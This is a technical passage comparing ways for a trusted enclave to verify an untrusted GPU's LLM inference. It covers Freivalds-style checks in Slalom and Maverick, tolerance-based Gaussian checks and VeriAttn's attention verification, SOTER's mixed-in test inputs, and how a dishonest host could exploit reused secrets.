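Each rejection narrows down r slightly. The host knows the error d in its own answer, so it learns from a rejection that d·r is not zero, which rules out at most a fraction ε of the possible vectors. In a small field, that adds up quickly. Modulo 7, there are 49 possible vectors with two entries. The first rejection rules out 7 of them, and each further one rules out 6 more, provided the host never repeats a multiple of an earlier error. After seven rejections only 6 vectors remain, and the eighth attempt is certain to succeed. With Slalom's ε of about 2⁻⁴⁰, a million rejections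 rule out less than a millionth of the possible vectors.

Reusing r matters more once a wrong answer has passed, because the host then knows an error d for which d·r = 0. It can add any multiple of d to every later output of that layer without failing the check, and can do the same in any other layer that shares r. With fresh vectors, each wrong answer would have only the same small chance of passing.

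Merbaum and colleagues correctly object that Slalom's reusable secret vector r leaks over a bounded number of queries, but only wrong answers leak anything, because correct ones pass whatever r is. An enclave that stops at the first rejection and draws a new r before it resumes gives the host only one chance per vector to pass a wrong answer. For LLaMA-3 8B, drawing a new r means reading the weights once more, which takes about 28 milliseconds if they are in memory. The objection is stronger against a verifier that keeps its vector after failures and uses a weaker check. With a single repetition and about a million possible values per entry, a million wrong answers could be enough to get one accepted.

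The enclave should also finish both repetitions before it reacts. If it stopped as soon as the first one failed, the host could tell from the timing which vector had exposed the error. A host with many attempts could then work on each vector separately, with about a one-in-a-million chance against each, instead of a one-in-a-trillion chance against both at once.

An enclave can also conceal the outcome of a check. *Verifiable Encodings for Secure Homomorphic Analytics* (2022), a paper on computing with encrypted data, describes a client that keeps sending requests as usual after a failure. It ends the session and stops using its secret key only when a counter reaches zero. An enclave could do the same with dummy inputs, but replacing r is simpler and avoids GPU work whose results would be discarded.

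### Maverick's check with fresh vectors

Replacing r normally means reading all of W to compute the new Wr. Maverick, by Merbaum and colleagues, avoids this by using vectors that are almost all zeros. If only 31 entries are non-zero, the enclave needs only 31 columns of W. On its own, such a vector would miss most changes to a single output.

An error-correcting code solves this problem. It turns the 4,096 outputs into a longer list of N numbers, so that changing even one output changes a large share of the list. The code is linear, so encoding the output vector y means multiplying it by a fixed, public matrix G with 4,096 rows and N columns. Before any input arrives, someone computes Q = WG, which encodes each row of W. Q contains no secrets, so the host or a third party can prepare it, and anyone can check it by repeating the computation.

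The check for one token has four steps.

1. The enclave receives the host's output y and encodes it as yG.
2. It picks t of the N positions at random and draws a random non-zero number for each. Together these form a vector e with N entries, of which all but t are zero.
3. It multiplies the t matching columns of Q by their random numbers and adds them up, which gives Qe.
4. It accepts y if x·(Qe) equals (yG)·e.

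A correct y always passes, because y = xW implies yG = xWG = xQ.

The matrices from the example modulo 7 show how the code spreads an error. A simple code encodes a pair of outputs (a, b) as the values of the line a + bz at z = 0, 1, …, 5. For x = (3, 4), the correct output is (3, 6), but the host returns (3, 2).

| z | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values, from xQ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
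| Values from the host's output | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Only one of the two outputs is wrong, but five of the six encoded values differ. Two different lines can meet at no more than one point, so any wrong output changes at least five values. If the enclave compares one random encoded value, it misses the error one time in six. Comparing one of the two original outputs at random would miss it half the time.

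The smallest share of positions that any error can change is the code's relative distance, δ. It is 5/6 in this example. Merbaum and colleagues prove that a wrong output passes one round of the check with probability at most

(1 − δ)ᵗ + 1/(|F| − 1),

where |F| is the number of elements in the field. The first term covers the case in which all t positions miss the changed part of the list. Each position misses it with probability at most 1 − δ. The second term covers the case in which at least one position hits a change but the random numbers happen to make the differences cancel. As in the ordinary Freivalds proof, at most one value of the last random number can cause this. There are |F| − 1 values to choose from, because zero is excluded.

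Merbaum and colleagues test single matrices with t = 31, a code with δ = 1/2 and a field of about 2 billion elements. The first term is 1/2³¹, or about 0.47 in a billion, and the second is about 0.50 in a billion. So one round misses a wrong output at most about once in a billion times, and two independent rounds both miss it at most about once in 10¹⁸.

The code in these tests repeats each number eight times, shuffles the copies, multiplies them by random factors and replaces each with the running total. It then shuffles, multiplies and totals a second time. Errors spread because a change in one number affects all the running totals after it. Encoding takes at most 4N arithmetic operations. Because the shuffles and factors are random, a particular instance of the code has a small chance of having a smaller distance than intended, and this chance adds to the soundness error.

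For the down-projection, N is 8 × 4,096 = 32,768. Two rounds take about 980,000 multiplications, nearly all of them to combine the columns of Q. This is 60 times fewer than computing the layer, but 27 times more than two repetitions of the precomputed check. The same counts for all 32 blocks of LLaMA-3 8B, with weights at 16 bits and the other stored numbers at 32, are:

| Method | Multiplications per token | Storage |
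|---|---|---|
| Computing the layers in the enclave | 6.98 billion | 14 GB |
| Precomputed check, two repetitions | 5.2 million | 21 MB |
| Maverick's check with fresh vectors, two rounds | 102 million | 223 GB |

The storage is large because Q has eight columns for every column of W. A code that only doubles the length of the list would reduce the storage to 56 GB. Merbaum and colleagues call storage for this prepared data a key bottleneck of their approach.

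### Maverick's measurements

Merbaum and colleagues first timed single products with square matrices, on one thread of a server CPU. At dimension 2¹⁴ (16,384), the verifier needed 7.27 milliseconds, while computing the product directly took 135.12 milliseconds. Hiding the input from the server took 3.31 milliseconds of the verifier's time. The check itself took 3.95 milliseconds and was 34 times as fast as computing the product. The advantage disappears for small matrices. At dimension 1,024, the verifier needed 0.41 milliseconds and the direct computation took 0.25 milliseconds.

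Preparing the largest matrix took 273 seconds, again including the data for hiding inputs. A verifier that did this itself would save time only after checking about 2,100 products with that matrix. Because the prepared data are public, one preparation can serve many verifiers, but a verifier that does not trust the publisher has to check the data, which takes a similar amount of work.

The tests with language models used two personal computers as verifiers, a laptop without a separate GPU and a desktop with a 16 GB GPU. Neither could hold Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, in memory. With Maverick, the laptop generated about 8 tokens per second and the desktop about 18, which was 81 to 270 times as fast as running the model locally. The speedup was this large because the local runs had to read part of the model from disk for every token, and a 128-token answer took the laptop close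 to an hour. An enclave with the weights in memory would run the model much faster locally, so its speedup would be smaller. With Llama 4, which has 400 billion weights, the laptop reached 7 to 15 tokens per second and the desktop 24 to 33.

The time spent on checking is more informative for an enclave. With Qwen3-32B, one verification took 8.5 milliseconds on the laptop and 4.8 on the desktop. The network was usually the bottleneck, because the laptop had to receive 13.8 MB of intermediate results per token, which took 0.12 seconds. Sending the same data from a GPU to an enclave in the same machine would take about a millisecond at the 15 GB/s that Chen and colleagues measured.

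In these tests the server ran the whole model, including the non-linear steps, and streamed the output of every matrix product. The verifier repeated the non-linear steps on those outputs to get the input of each product, then checked the products. An enclave could do the same instead of sending out an input for each layer and waiting for the answer, which would avoid the delay of hundreds of exchanges per token. Its non-linear steps would have to match the GPU's to the last bit, or results from an honest server would fail the check. Merbaum and colleagues ensure this by building those steps from a few basic operations with standardised results, always performed in the same order.

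Another test more closely resembles an enclave working with an accelerator. A trusted GPU had an untrusted GPU in the same machine compute the matrix products of Qwen2.5-72B on masked inputs. The pair generated 18 to 22 tokens per second, and the trusted GPU spent 19 to 27 milliseconds on each token. These times exclude preparing the masks.

### What an enclave gains from fresh vectors

Merbaum and colleagues measured throughput for Qwen3-32B and Llama 4 with reused vectors instead of fresh ones. They computed the products Qe in advance, kept them secret and used them for all requests, much as Slalom does with Wr. For Qwen3-32B, the products and some scaling factors took up only 84 MB.

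In a separate test of the overhead of fresh vectors, the desktop replaced its vectors after every request. Maverick took about 1.5 seconds to do this, while drawing a new r and recomputing Wr took more than 7 seconds. For short requests, Maverick's sustained throughput was 1.5 to 3 times that of recomputing Wr. For longer requests, throughput was the same because either method could finish in the background while the model was generating text.

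This advantage depends on where the weights are stored. The desktop had to read 32 GB of weights from disk to recompute Wr, while Maverick read only 747 MB of Q, though all of Q took up 256 GB. An enclave that holds the same weights in memory could read them in less than 0.1 seconds at 500 GB/s, so there would be little reason to store Q, which is eight times as large.

One advantage of fresh vectors is that there is no long-lived secret to steal, provided the enclave draws e only after copying y into private memory. With Slalom's method, a host that learned r through a side channel could forge results until the enclave replaced r, whereas learning a fresh e would not help it forge the result for the next token. The enclave could even leave Q in the host's memory if it checked every column it fetched against a hash. The host would see which columns the enclave chose, but too late to change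 its answer.

The trusted module in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* also uses fresh vectors, but without a code, so it multiplies the full matrix by the new vector every time. The check is optional and was off in all the reported measurements.

An enclave can also get fresh randomness with little computation by delaying the check. Maverick has a mode that checks all the tokens of a response together at the end. As each token arrives, the verifier multiplies the input and output of every layer by a new secret random number and adds the results to that layer's running totals, one for inputs and one for outputs. If every output was correct, the output total equals the input total multiplied by W. The check misses an incorrect output with probability 1/|F|, which a second pair of totals reduces to about 2⁻⁶² in Maverick's field. This is the left-hand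 version of Freivalds' check, with the tokens of one response as the batch.

For its final test, an enclave with the weights in memory could run each layer once on the total of the inputs, without needing Q or a stored Wr. Checking a 500-token response from LLaMA-3 8B would then take about as much extra computation as processing a single token, plus 2.6 million multiplications per token for each pair of totals. But the enclave must either hold back the whole response until the check succeeds or show the user text that may be wrong. Merbaum and colleagues found that delaying the check raised throughput by at most 8%, because their check of each token already took little computation.

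## Checking floating-point results, attention and softmax

Freivalds' check accepts a result only if two numbers agree exactly. That works in a finite field, but GPUs normally run language models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation, so the order of additions can change the result. A 16-bit floating-point number (FP16) has 11 significant binary digits, so between 2,048 and 4,096 it can represent only even integers. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,049, which rounds back to 2,048, and the same happens if we add 1 again. But adding the two 1s first and then 2,048 gives 2,050. GPUs usually add in 32 bits, where the order still matters but the rounding errors are smaller.

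Each output of the down-projection is a sum of 14,336 products, which the GPU divides among many parallel threads. How it divides them affects the order of addition and depends on the hardware, the software and the number of tokens processed together, so two honest GPUs can return slightly different outputs. Even with a fixed order of addition, an exact test would still reject honest results, because the enclave compares x·(Wr) with y·r, and the two calculations round differently. The enclave can avoid this by having the GPU compute with integers or by accepting small differences.

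### Converting the model to integers

Adding integers gives the same sum in any order. In Slalom, Tramèr and Boneh multiply every weight and input by 2⁸ = 256 and round to the nearest integer, which keeps 8 binary digits after the point. A weight of 0.3 becomes 77 and an input of 1.7 becomes 435. Their product is 33,495 at a scale of 256² = 65,536, which represents 0.511; the exact answer is 0.51. After each layer, Slalom divides the result by 256 and rounds again to restore the original scale. The GPU does the arithmetic in 32-bit floating point, which represents integers exactly up to 2²⁴, so the prime, 2²⁴ − 3, is just below this limit.

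The rounding cost at most half a percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test:

| Network | Original accuracy | Accuracy with integers |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 71.0% | 70.6% |
| MobileNet | 70.7% | 70.5% |
| ResNet with 50 layers | 76.9% | 76.4% |

The integers must also stay small enough for the field. Numbers modulo p have no sign, so the enclave treats the upper half of the range as negative. With Slalom's prime, results must lie between −8,388,606 and 8,388,606, which at a scale of 65,536 means between −128 and 128. A correct output of 130, for example, corresponds to the integer 8,519,680, which is too large. Modulo p it equals −8,257,533, which the enclave converts to about −126.

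Freivalds' check cannot detect this wrap-around, because −8,257,533 is the correct result modulo p. Tramèr and Boneh found that values stayed within range in the networks they tested, but a fixed scale does not guarantee this for other models. In the down-projection, the sum of 14,336 products with the same sign would reach 128 if they averaged just 0.009.

In Maverick, Merbaum and colleagues rule out wrap-around for every possible input by choosing the scale to suit each matrix.

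1. For each output, they divide its weights by a common step so that the largest becomes 127 or −127, and round them all to integers.
2. They add up the absolute values of each output's integer weights and call the largest of these totals L.
3. They choose a bound A such that A × L is at most (q − 1)/2, where q = 2³¹ − 2²⁷ + 1 is their prime.
4. During inference, the verifier scales each input vector so that its largest entry becomes A or −A, and rounds.

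No output can then exceed A × L, so none wraps around. For the down-projection, L is at most 14,336 × 127, or about 1.82 million, so A can be at least 552 and each input can take at least 1,105 different values. With Slalom's smaller prime, the same rule would guarantee only A = 4, or nine values, which is very coarse. In practice L is smaller than this bound, because most weights are well below the largest.

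A 31-bit field is large enough because the verifier returns to floating point after every matrix product and rescales the next input. If the computation stayed in the field across layers, the bound on the integers would grow by a factor of L with each layer.

Merbaum and colleagues measured the loss of quality from rounding by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Perplexity rose from 7.9435 to 7.9464 for Qwen3-32B (0.04%) and from 3.6744 to 3.6748 for Qwen2.5-72B (0.01%). For Llama 4 it fell from 5.1508 to 5.1414 (0.2%). The reference versions of Qwen3-32B and Llama 4 already had 8-bit floating-point weights, so their figures leave out any loss from that earlier rounding. Only Qwen2.5-72B started from 16-bit weights.

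With either method, the enclave's guarantee applies to the integer version of the model, so the owner's commitment must cover the integer weights. The conversion also increases traffic, because a number in Maverick's field takes 4 bytes, compared with 2 for FP16. Merbaum and colleagues reduce the average to 2.9 bytes by packing small outputs more tightly.

### Accepting small differences

The enclave can keep floating-point arithmetic if it accepts differences up to a tolerance ε. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) draws the entries of r from the standard normal distribution. The enclave accepts Y if every entry of Yr is within ε of the matching entry of X(Wr).

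Ji and colleagues mainly wanted to detect accidental errors in supercomputers. The older Huang–Abraham scheme compares plain row and column sums, so it misses some common faults. For example, if the correct product has rows (5, 6) and (7, 6) and a memory fault swaps its columns, the result has rows (6, 5) and (6, 7). The row sums are still 11 and 13, and both column sums are 12. Multiplying by a random vector gives the columns different weights, so it would almost always reveal the swap.

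The chance of missing an error depends on its size. Let d₁, d₂, … be the errors in one token's outputs. The discrepancy in the test is d₁r₁ + d₂r₂ + …, a weighted sum of independent normal variables. Such a sum is itself normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation

σ = √(d₁² + d₂² + …).

The test accepts if the discrepancy lies between −ε and ε, which happens with probability 2Φ(ε/σ) − 1, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. If the enclave checks several tokens together, they must all pass, so the bound uses the token with the largest σ. With k independent vectors, a wrong result passes with probability at most

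(2Φ(ε/σ) − 1)ᵏ.

| Size of the error, σ | Chance that one test accepts it | Chance that ten tests accept it |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the tolerance | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Half the tolerance | 95% | 63% |
| Equal to the tolerance | 68% | 2.2% |
| 10 times the tolerance | 8% | 1 in 100 billion |
| 100 times the tolerance | 0.8% | 1 in 10²¹ |

Matching Slalom's soundness error of about 2⁻⁴⁰ takes six tests when a result is off by 100 times the tolerance, and 73 when it is off by an amount equal to the tolerance.

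### How large the tolerance has to be

The enclave cannot use a tiny tolerance, because the random vector also multiplies the rounding errors in an honest result. If these errors have size h for a token, the discrepancy has a standard deviation of about h and is occasionally several times larger. With ten random vectors, checking 224 matrix products per token for a 500-token response from LLaMA-3 8B takes 1.12 million comparisons. To reject fewer than one in a thousand honest responses, the enclave needs a tolerance of about 6h.

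Rounding errors from an honest accelerator also grow with the size of the outputs. A single tolerance loose enough for tokens with very large outputs is too loose for the rest, so it would be better to scale the tolerance to the size of each token's outputs.

A rough estimate suggests that this tolerance is small enough to detect an 8-bit copy of the model. Rounding an output to FP16 typically changes it by about 0.02%. Rounding the weights of the down-projection to 8 bits changes its outputs by about 1%, if the weights are roughly normally distributed. This 1% change is about eight times a tolerance of 6h, so one test would accept the result about 10% of the time, and ten tests would all accept it less than once in a billion times.

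Bfloat16, another common 16-bit format, has three fewer significant binary digits, so the rounding errors in an honest computation are eight times as large. The error from using 8-bit weights is then about equal to the tolerance, which leaves no margin between them. A single result computed with 8-bit weights would pass all ten tests a few percent of the time. A host that used 8-bit weights in every layer would still almost certainly fail a check within the first token.

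### Small errors that a host chooses deliberately

An error a third the size of the tolerance passes all ten tests 97% of the time. With a tolerance of 6h, this error is 2h, or twice the honest rounding error of all 4,096 outputs combined. The host can put all of it in one output of its choice, which with FP16 would shift that output by about 2.5% of a typical output's size. In a finite field, by contrast, the check detects the smallest possible change as reliably as a large one.

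Such errors can add up over layers. Each block of LLaMA-3 8B adds two results to a token's running representation, one from attention and one from the down-projection, for a total of 64 additions. If the host shifts the same entry in each result by 2.5% of a typical output, the shifts add up to 160%. The enclave does not detect this build-up because it checks each layer against the inputs that layer received, which already contain the earlier errors. Later layers may dampen or amplify the shifts, so a tolerance for each layer does not by itself limit the change in the final answer. If the two most likely next tokens have almost equal scores, a small shift could swap them.

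Chen and colleagues, who use the Gaussian check in VeriAttn, consider errors within the tolerance harmless because language models usually work well with low-precision arithmetic. They compared VeriAttn with ordinary inference on 100 generated tokens from each of four models. The most likely token was the same every time, and the models' scores for possible next tokens differed by at most 0.0031. This is good evidence that rounding errors from an honest accelerator do no harm. But they did not test the errors an adversary would choose, which are those that change the answer most.

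### Why attention needs different checks

For each token, the attention step combines information from that token and earlier ones. It uses vectors called queries, keys and values, which have 128 numbers each in LLaMA-3 8B. That model has 32 attention heads. Each head computes its own query for every token, while each group of four heads shares one key and one value per token. For one token in one head, attention has four steps.

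1. Multiply the token's query by the key of each token up to and including itself, and divide by √128. This gives one score per token.
2. Take the exponential of each score.
3. Add up the value vectors, each multiplied by its exponential.
4. Divide the result by the sum of the exponentials.

The exponentials and the final division together are called softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

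The precomputed check needs a fixed matrix, but keys and values depend on the user's text. Freivalds' check also works only for linear operations, and the exponential is not linear. In the usual split, the GPU therefore returns the scores, and the enclave computes softmax and sends the weights back for the GPU to combine the values. VeriAttn, which Chen and colleagues published in June 2026, lets the GPU compute the scores, exponentials and weighted sums without stopping. The enclave then checks the exponentials and weighted sums, and does the division itself. Because the exponentials are not integers, VeriAttn uses the Gaussian check with a tolerance.

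### Checking the weighted sums of values

During decoding, the value cache is a matrix V that holds the values of all earlier tokens, with one row of 128 numbers per token. Each new token adds a row to V, but existing rows never change. The enclave can therefore keep the product Vr for a secret vector r and extend it by one number per token.

For example, let r = (2, −1) and let the first two value vectors be (1, 3) and (2, 0). The enclave stores their dot products with r, −1 and 4. When a third token arrives with the value (0, 5), it appends −5 to the list. If the three exponentials are 1, 2 and 1, the GPU should return (1, 3) + 2·(2, 0) + (0, 5) = (5, 8). The enclave takes the dot product of this with r and gets 5·2 − 8 = 2. It compares that with the sum of its stored numbers weighted by the exponentials, −1 + 2·4 − 5, which is also 2.

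With 6,000 tokens in the cache, this check, including the update, takes about 6,300 multiplications per head, while computing the weighted sum takes 768,000. In prefill, the enclave computes Vr once for the whole prompt and uses it to check every token.

### Checking the exponentials

VeriAttn checks the exponentials using the fact that multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. The enclave draws a secret whole number aᵢ between 1 and N for each token i. It raises each claimed exponential yᵢ to the power aᵢ, multiplies the results and takes the logarithm. If every yᵢ is the exponential of its score sᵢ, the logarithm equals a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … .

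Suppose the scores are 1 and 2 and the secret numbers are 3 and 1. The correct exponentials are 2.718 and 7.389, and 2.718³ × 7.389 is about 148.4, whose natural logarithm is 5, matching 3·1 + 1·2. If the GPU returns 7.5 instead of 7.389, the logarithm is 5.015. To hide the difference, the GPU would have to lower the other exponential by an amount that can't be calculated without the ratio of the secret numbers, 3 to 1.

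The enclave does not need the individual scores. Every score is the product of the same query with a different key, so the enclave can add up the keys, each multiplied by its secret number, and multiply the total by the query once. This way the test covers the scores as well as the exponentials. The enclave needs only one logarithm per token and head, whereas computing softmax itself would take thousands of exponentials. (The product of thousands of exponentials can be too large or too small for floating point, so the enclave stores its scale separately.)

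The enclave saves work only if it uses the same secret numbers for every token's query, because it can then extend the weighted sum of keys from one token to the next. VeriAttn's pseudocode draws separate numbers for each query, which would make adding up the keys as much work as computing all the scores.

Let R be the difference between the logarithm and the expected sum. The enclave multiplies R by a secret normal random number and accepts if the result is smaller than a tolerance ε′. It does this g times for each set of secret numbers aᵢ, and uses k sets. Chen and colleagues prove that the exponentials for one token in one head, if any are wrong, pass with probability at most

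[1/N + (2Φ(ε′/σ′) − 1)ᵍ]ᵏ.

The term 1/N is the chance that errors in several exponentials cancel exactly. It drops out if only one exponential is wrong, because a single error has nothing to cancel it. The other term covers errors that do not cancel but still pass within the tolerance. σ′ is the smallest R that such errors leave. With N = 1,000, σ′ = 100ε′ and g = k = 2, the bound is about one in a million.

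The bound gives limited assurance because σ′ depends on the errors the host chooses. Two opposite errors that nearly cancel can leave R small, which makes the second term large. Multiplying R by a normal random number doesn't help, because a number close to zero lets some large errors through. The enclave already knows R, so it could instead compare R directly with a fixed limit and reject everything above it.

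### What the GPU has to send back

The enclave needs every exponential, both for the two checks and for the sum in the final division. Their number grows with the square of the prompt length. For one block of LLaMA-3 8B and a 6,000-token prompt in FP16, the transfers are:

| Data | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | to the GPU | 74 MB |
| Exponentials | to the enclave | 2.3 GB |
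| Weighted sums of values | to the enclave | 49 MB |

For all 32 blocks, the exponentials take up 74 GB, more than four times the size of the model's weights. Sending them takes 4.9 seconds at the 15 GB/s that Chen and colleagues measured between the GPU and shared memory. Nearly half the entries are zeros because tokens do not attend to later tokens, so leaving out the zeros would save almost half the time. The usual split has to send two matrices of this size, one in each direction.

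FP16 may not be suitable for the exponentials. Its smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, or e^−16.6, so even an honest GPU can round smaller exponentials to zero. The enclave rejects zeros because they have no logarithm. A 32-bit format would solve this but double the amount of data transferred.

The transfer is slow partly because the TEE forces all data through the shared region of memory, which requires an extra copy. GPU drivers normally speed up transfers by pinning memory, which fixes it in place so that the GPU can access it directly, but Chen and colleagues could not pin the shared region inside a TDX machine. The problem remains when the GPU has its own TEE. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) reports that encrypted transfers between CPU and GPU were the main bottleneck in tests with TDX and an NVIDIA H100.

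VeriAttn hides part of the delay by dividing the work into groups of heads and, within each group, into batches of rows. While the enclave checks one batch, the next is in transit and the GPU is computing the one after that. For long prompts, Chen and colleagues use 8 groups of heads and 32 batches.

In decoding, the GPU returns only the new token's exponentials. With 6,000 tokens in the cache, these total 12 MB for the whole model and take less than a millisecond to transfer. The keys and values become the bottleneck if they no longer fit in GPU memory. LLaMA-3 8B stores 131 KB of them per token, so moving those for 8,000 tokens to the GPU takes about 70 milliseconds, and the GPU needs them again for every new token. VeriAttn therefore sends only some of them to the GPU, and the enclave processes the rest in place. The enclave then adds the two weighted sums together, adds the two sums of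 exponentials together, and divides the first total by the second.

### VeriAttn's measurements

Chen and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 14 billion weights on a TDX machine with 16 virtual processors and an NVIDIA H20 GPU. They compared VeriAttn with the usual split and with running everything in the TEE.

| Test | Speedup over the usual split | Speedup over the TEE alone |
|---|---|---|
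| Prefill, 6,000-token prompt | 2.60 to 3.38 times | 3.14 to 5.19 times |
| Decoding, 10,000-token output | 3.86 to 5.42 times | 2.21 to 3.15 times |
| Attention only, prefill | 4.19 to 4.62 times | 3.05 to 3.49 times |
| Attention only, decoding | 2.88 to 3.12 times | 2.31 to 2.70 times |

The decoding results come from a test in which the GPU could store the keys and values of only 2,000 tokens. For LLaMA-3 8B, these take up 262 MB of the GPU's 96 GB. This limit resembles conditions on a busy server, where other users' requests fill the memory, but the gains could be quite different on a GPU with room for the whole cache. In a separate test with no keys or values stored on the GPU, VeriAttn was usually fastest when it sent 40% to 60% of them to the GPU, which was up to 1.7 times as fast as sending them all.

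Both checks were much faster than recomputing the results in the TEE. For Qwen3-14B with a 6,000-token prompt, checking the exponentials took 0.12 seconds, while recomputing them took 2.34 seconds. For the weighted sums, the times were 0.036 and 0.41 seconds. In decoding, the checks were 14 to 16 times as fast as recomputing.

To set the tolerance, Chen and colleagues ran the checks on correct results and doubled the largest discrepancy they saw. They then ran 1,000 trials of each check with corrupted results and 1,000 with correct ones, using ten repetitions. The checks detected every corruption and rejected no correct result.

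The errors in these trials were fairly easy to detect, however. Each corrupted number changed by 1% of its value or by 0.01, whichever was larger. Many exponentials are much smaller than 0.01, so subtracting 0.01 makes them negative, and the enclave rejects negative numbers without the logarithm test. The trials included no errors close to the tolerance and none designed to cancel out. Although the enclave accepted all thousand correct results, the false alarm rate could still be up to about 0.3% per check, which would often interrupt long responses.

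### Reusing the secret numbers

VeriAttn's error bounds require the host's errors to be independent of the secret numbers. The proof for exponentials ensures this by having the GPU commit to its results before the enclave draws the numbers. But in VeriAttn's algorithms, the enclave draws them once, before inference starts, and then reuses them. The first use is harmless because the host has no information about the numbers, but after that the host can get information about them from the enclave's responses.

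In a large finite field, a rejection reveals almost nothing. With a tolerance, the host can choose errors that the enclave is about equally likely to accept or reject, so each decision reveals much more. Suppose the enclave uses one vector for every check, with entries of 0.8 and −1.3 for two outputs and a tolerance of 0.01. The host adds errors of different sizes to the first output. The enclave accepts errors up to 0.0125, so the host learns that the first entry is 0.8 or −0.8. It finds the size of the second entry in the same way.

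The host then adds 1.3 to the first output and 0.8 to the second. These changes contribute 1.04 and −1.04 to the discrepancy, so they cancel. The error is about 150 times the tolerance, and a check using a vector unknown to the host would accept it only 0.5% of the time. The attack takes about twenty attempts, including one more if the host guesses the signs wrong. Using ten vectors makes the attack harder because the errors have to cancel for all of them, but the enclave's reaction to each attempt still reveals something about the vectors.

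*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) shows a related weakness in masking, where an attacker can algebraically combine several queries that share precomputed secrets.

The attack on the Gaussian check works only if the enclave keeps its secret vectors after a rejection. If it stops at the first rejection and draws new vectors, the bound still holds for the first large error, because until then the host has seen only acceptances. To draw new vectors for attention, the enclave has to reread the stored keys and values. For 6,000 tokens in LLaMA-3 8B, these take up 786 MB, and reading them takes only about 1.6 milliseconds at 500 GB/s. But an honest host can also fail a check that has a tolerance, and if the enclave ignores occasional failures and keeps its vectors, it gives a dishonest host the information needed for the attack.

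### Other ways to verify attention

Cryptographic proofs can cover attention without a TEE, but they take far longer. In Chen and colleagues' tests, zkLLM, a proof system for language models, was about a hundred times slower than VeriAttn. Merbaum and colleagues cite figures showing that FlashProve, Anthropic's proof system, takes 58.8 seconds to prove a single token of Llama 4 after a 1,024-token prompt, and that verifying the proof takes about 21 seconds.

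In Maverick, the verifier computes attention itself, so it needs no separate check. For a 6,000-token prompt in LLaMA-3 8B, attention in prefill requires 4.7 trillion multiplications, which take about 8 seconds at the CPU speed that Chen and colleagues list, plus 18 billion exponentials. Sending the exponentials back from the GPU takes 4.9 seconds, and VeriAttn can check them during the transfer. In decoding, the enclave mainly reads the 786 MB of keys and values for each token, which takes about 1.6 milliseconds. By these estimates, an enclave with enough memory bandwidth gains from offloading attention in prefill but could compute it itself in decoding.

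## Mixing in test inputs with known answers

Instead of checking the results it will use, as Freivalds' check does, the enclave can test whether the host computes correctly in general. It mixes the real inputs with test inputs whose correct outputs it already knows, and stops if the host gets any of these wrong. If the host cannot tell which inputs are tests, it risks being caught every time it alters a result.

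*SOTER* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of this kind for companies that install their models on customers' devices. The company trusts only the SGX enclave in each device. The attacker might be a competitor who wants to copy the model or spoil its results, so SOTER also hides the weights by multiplying them by secret numbers.

SOTER divides a model into operators, which are single steps such as a matrix product or a convolution. It sends each suitable operator to the GPU with 80% probability and keeps the rest in the enclave. The first two operators always stay in the enclave so that the host doesn't know what goes into the first operator on the GPU.

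### How SOTER makes its test inputs

If the enclave used a small, fixed set of test inputs, the host would soon notice the repeats. It could then answer them correctly and cheat on everything else. If the enclave created a new test input every time, it would have to compute the correct output itself. Shen and colleagues found that this could take the CPU up to 30 times as long as the GPU.

Their solution is to make new test inputs by combining a few stored ones. For the down-projection, it would work as follows.

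1. Before any real input arrives, the enclave generates ten random inputs, m₁ to m₁₀, runs the layer on each of them and stores the ten pairs of inputs and outputs.
2. When it has a real input x to send, it draws random coefficients α₁ to α₁₀ and computes a test input, m = α₁m₁ + … + α₁₀m₁₀.
3. It sends x and m to the GPU in random order.
4. It combines the stored outputs with the same coefficients. Because the layer is linear, α₁(m₁W) + … + α₁₀(m₁₀W) equals mW, the correct output for m.
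5. It compares this with the GPU's output for m. If they match, it accepts the output for x. Otherwise it stops, and draws new secrets before it starts again.

SOTER adds a test input whenever the enclave sends data to the GPU. It can combine a random selection of the ten pairs instead of all ten.

In the earlier example modulo 7, the matrix has rows (2, 5) and (1, 3). It maps the input (2, 1) to (5, 6) and the input (1, 5) to (0, 6), and the enclave stores both pairs. With coefficients 3 and 2, the test input is 3·(2, 1) + 2·(1, 5) = (8, 13), or (1, 6) modulo 7. The enclave computes the expected output from the stored outputs with the same coefficients, which gives 3·(5, 6) + 2·(0, 6) = (15, 30), or (1, 2) modulo 7. Multiplying (1, 6) by the matrix gives the same result, but the enclave does not need to do that multiplication.

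Combining outputs like this works only for linear operators. Shen and colleagues state the rule for every operator that SOTER can offload, including ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. But ReLU is not linear: for the inputs 1 and −1, it gives 1 and 0, which add up to 1, while ReLU of their sum is 0. An enclave that tested ReLU this way would reject correct results. Of the 41 operators that SOTER can offload in the image classifier VGG19, only 18 are linear.

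A later system, TSQP, applies the same idea to models with 8-bit weights. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on mobile devices, reports that TSQP offloads the 8-bit operations but keeps the scaling factors, which turn the results back into usable numbers, in the enclave. Saini, Jiang and Liu studied both systems and report in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* that TSQP makes its test inputs the same way as SOTER.

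### What the tests detect

Suppose the enclave sends b real inputs and c test inputs in random order, and the host cannot tell them apart. If the host alters the output for one input, it escapes detection only if that input is a real one. Whichever one it picks, the probability of this is

b/(b + c).

If the host alters the outputs for k inputs, it escapes only if all k are real. The probability is then a product of k factors,

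b/(b + c) × (b − 1)/(b + c − 1) × … × (b − k + 1)/(b + c − k + 1).

| Real inputs | Test inputs | Inputs with altered outputs | Chance that the host escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 512 | 1 | 1 | 99.8% |
| 512 | 1 | 256 | 50% |
| 512 | 512 | 1 | 50% |
| 512 | 512 | 10 | 0.09% |
| 512 | 1 | all 513 | 0 |

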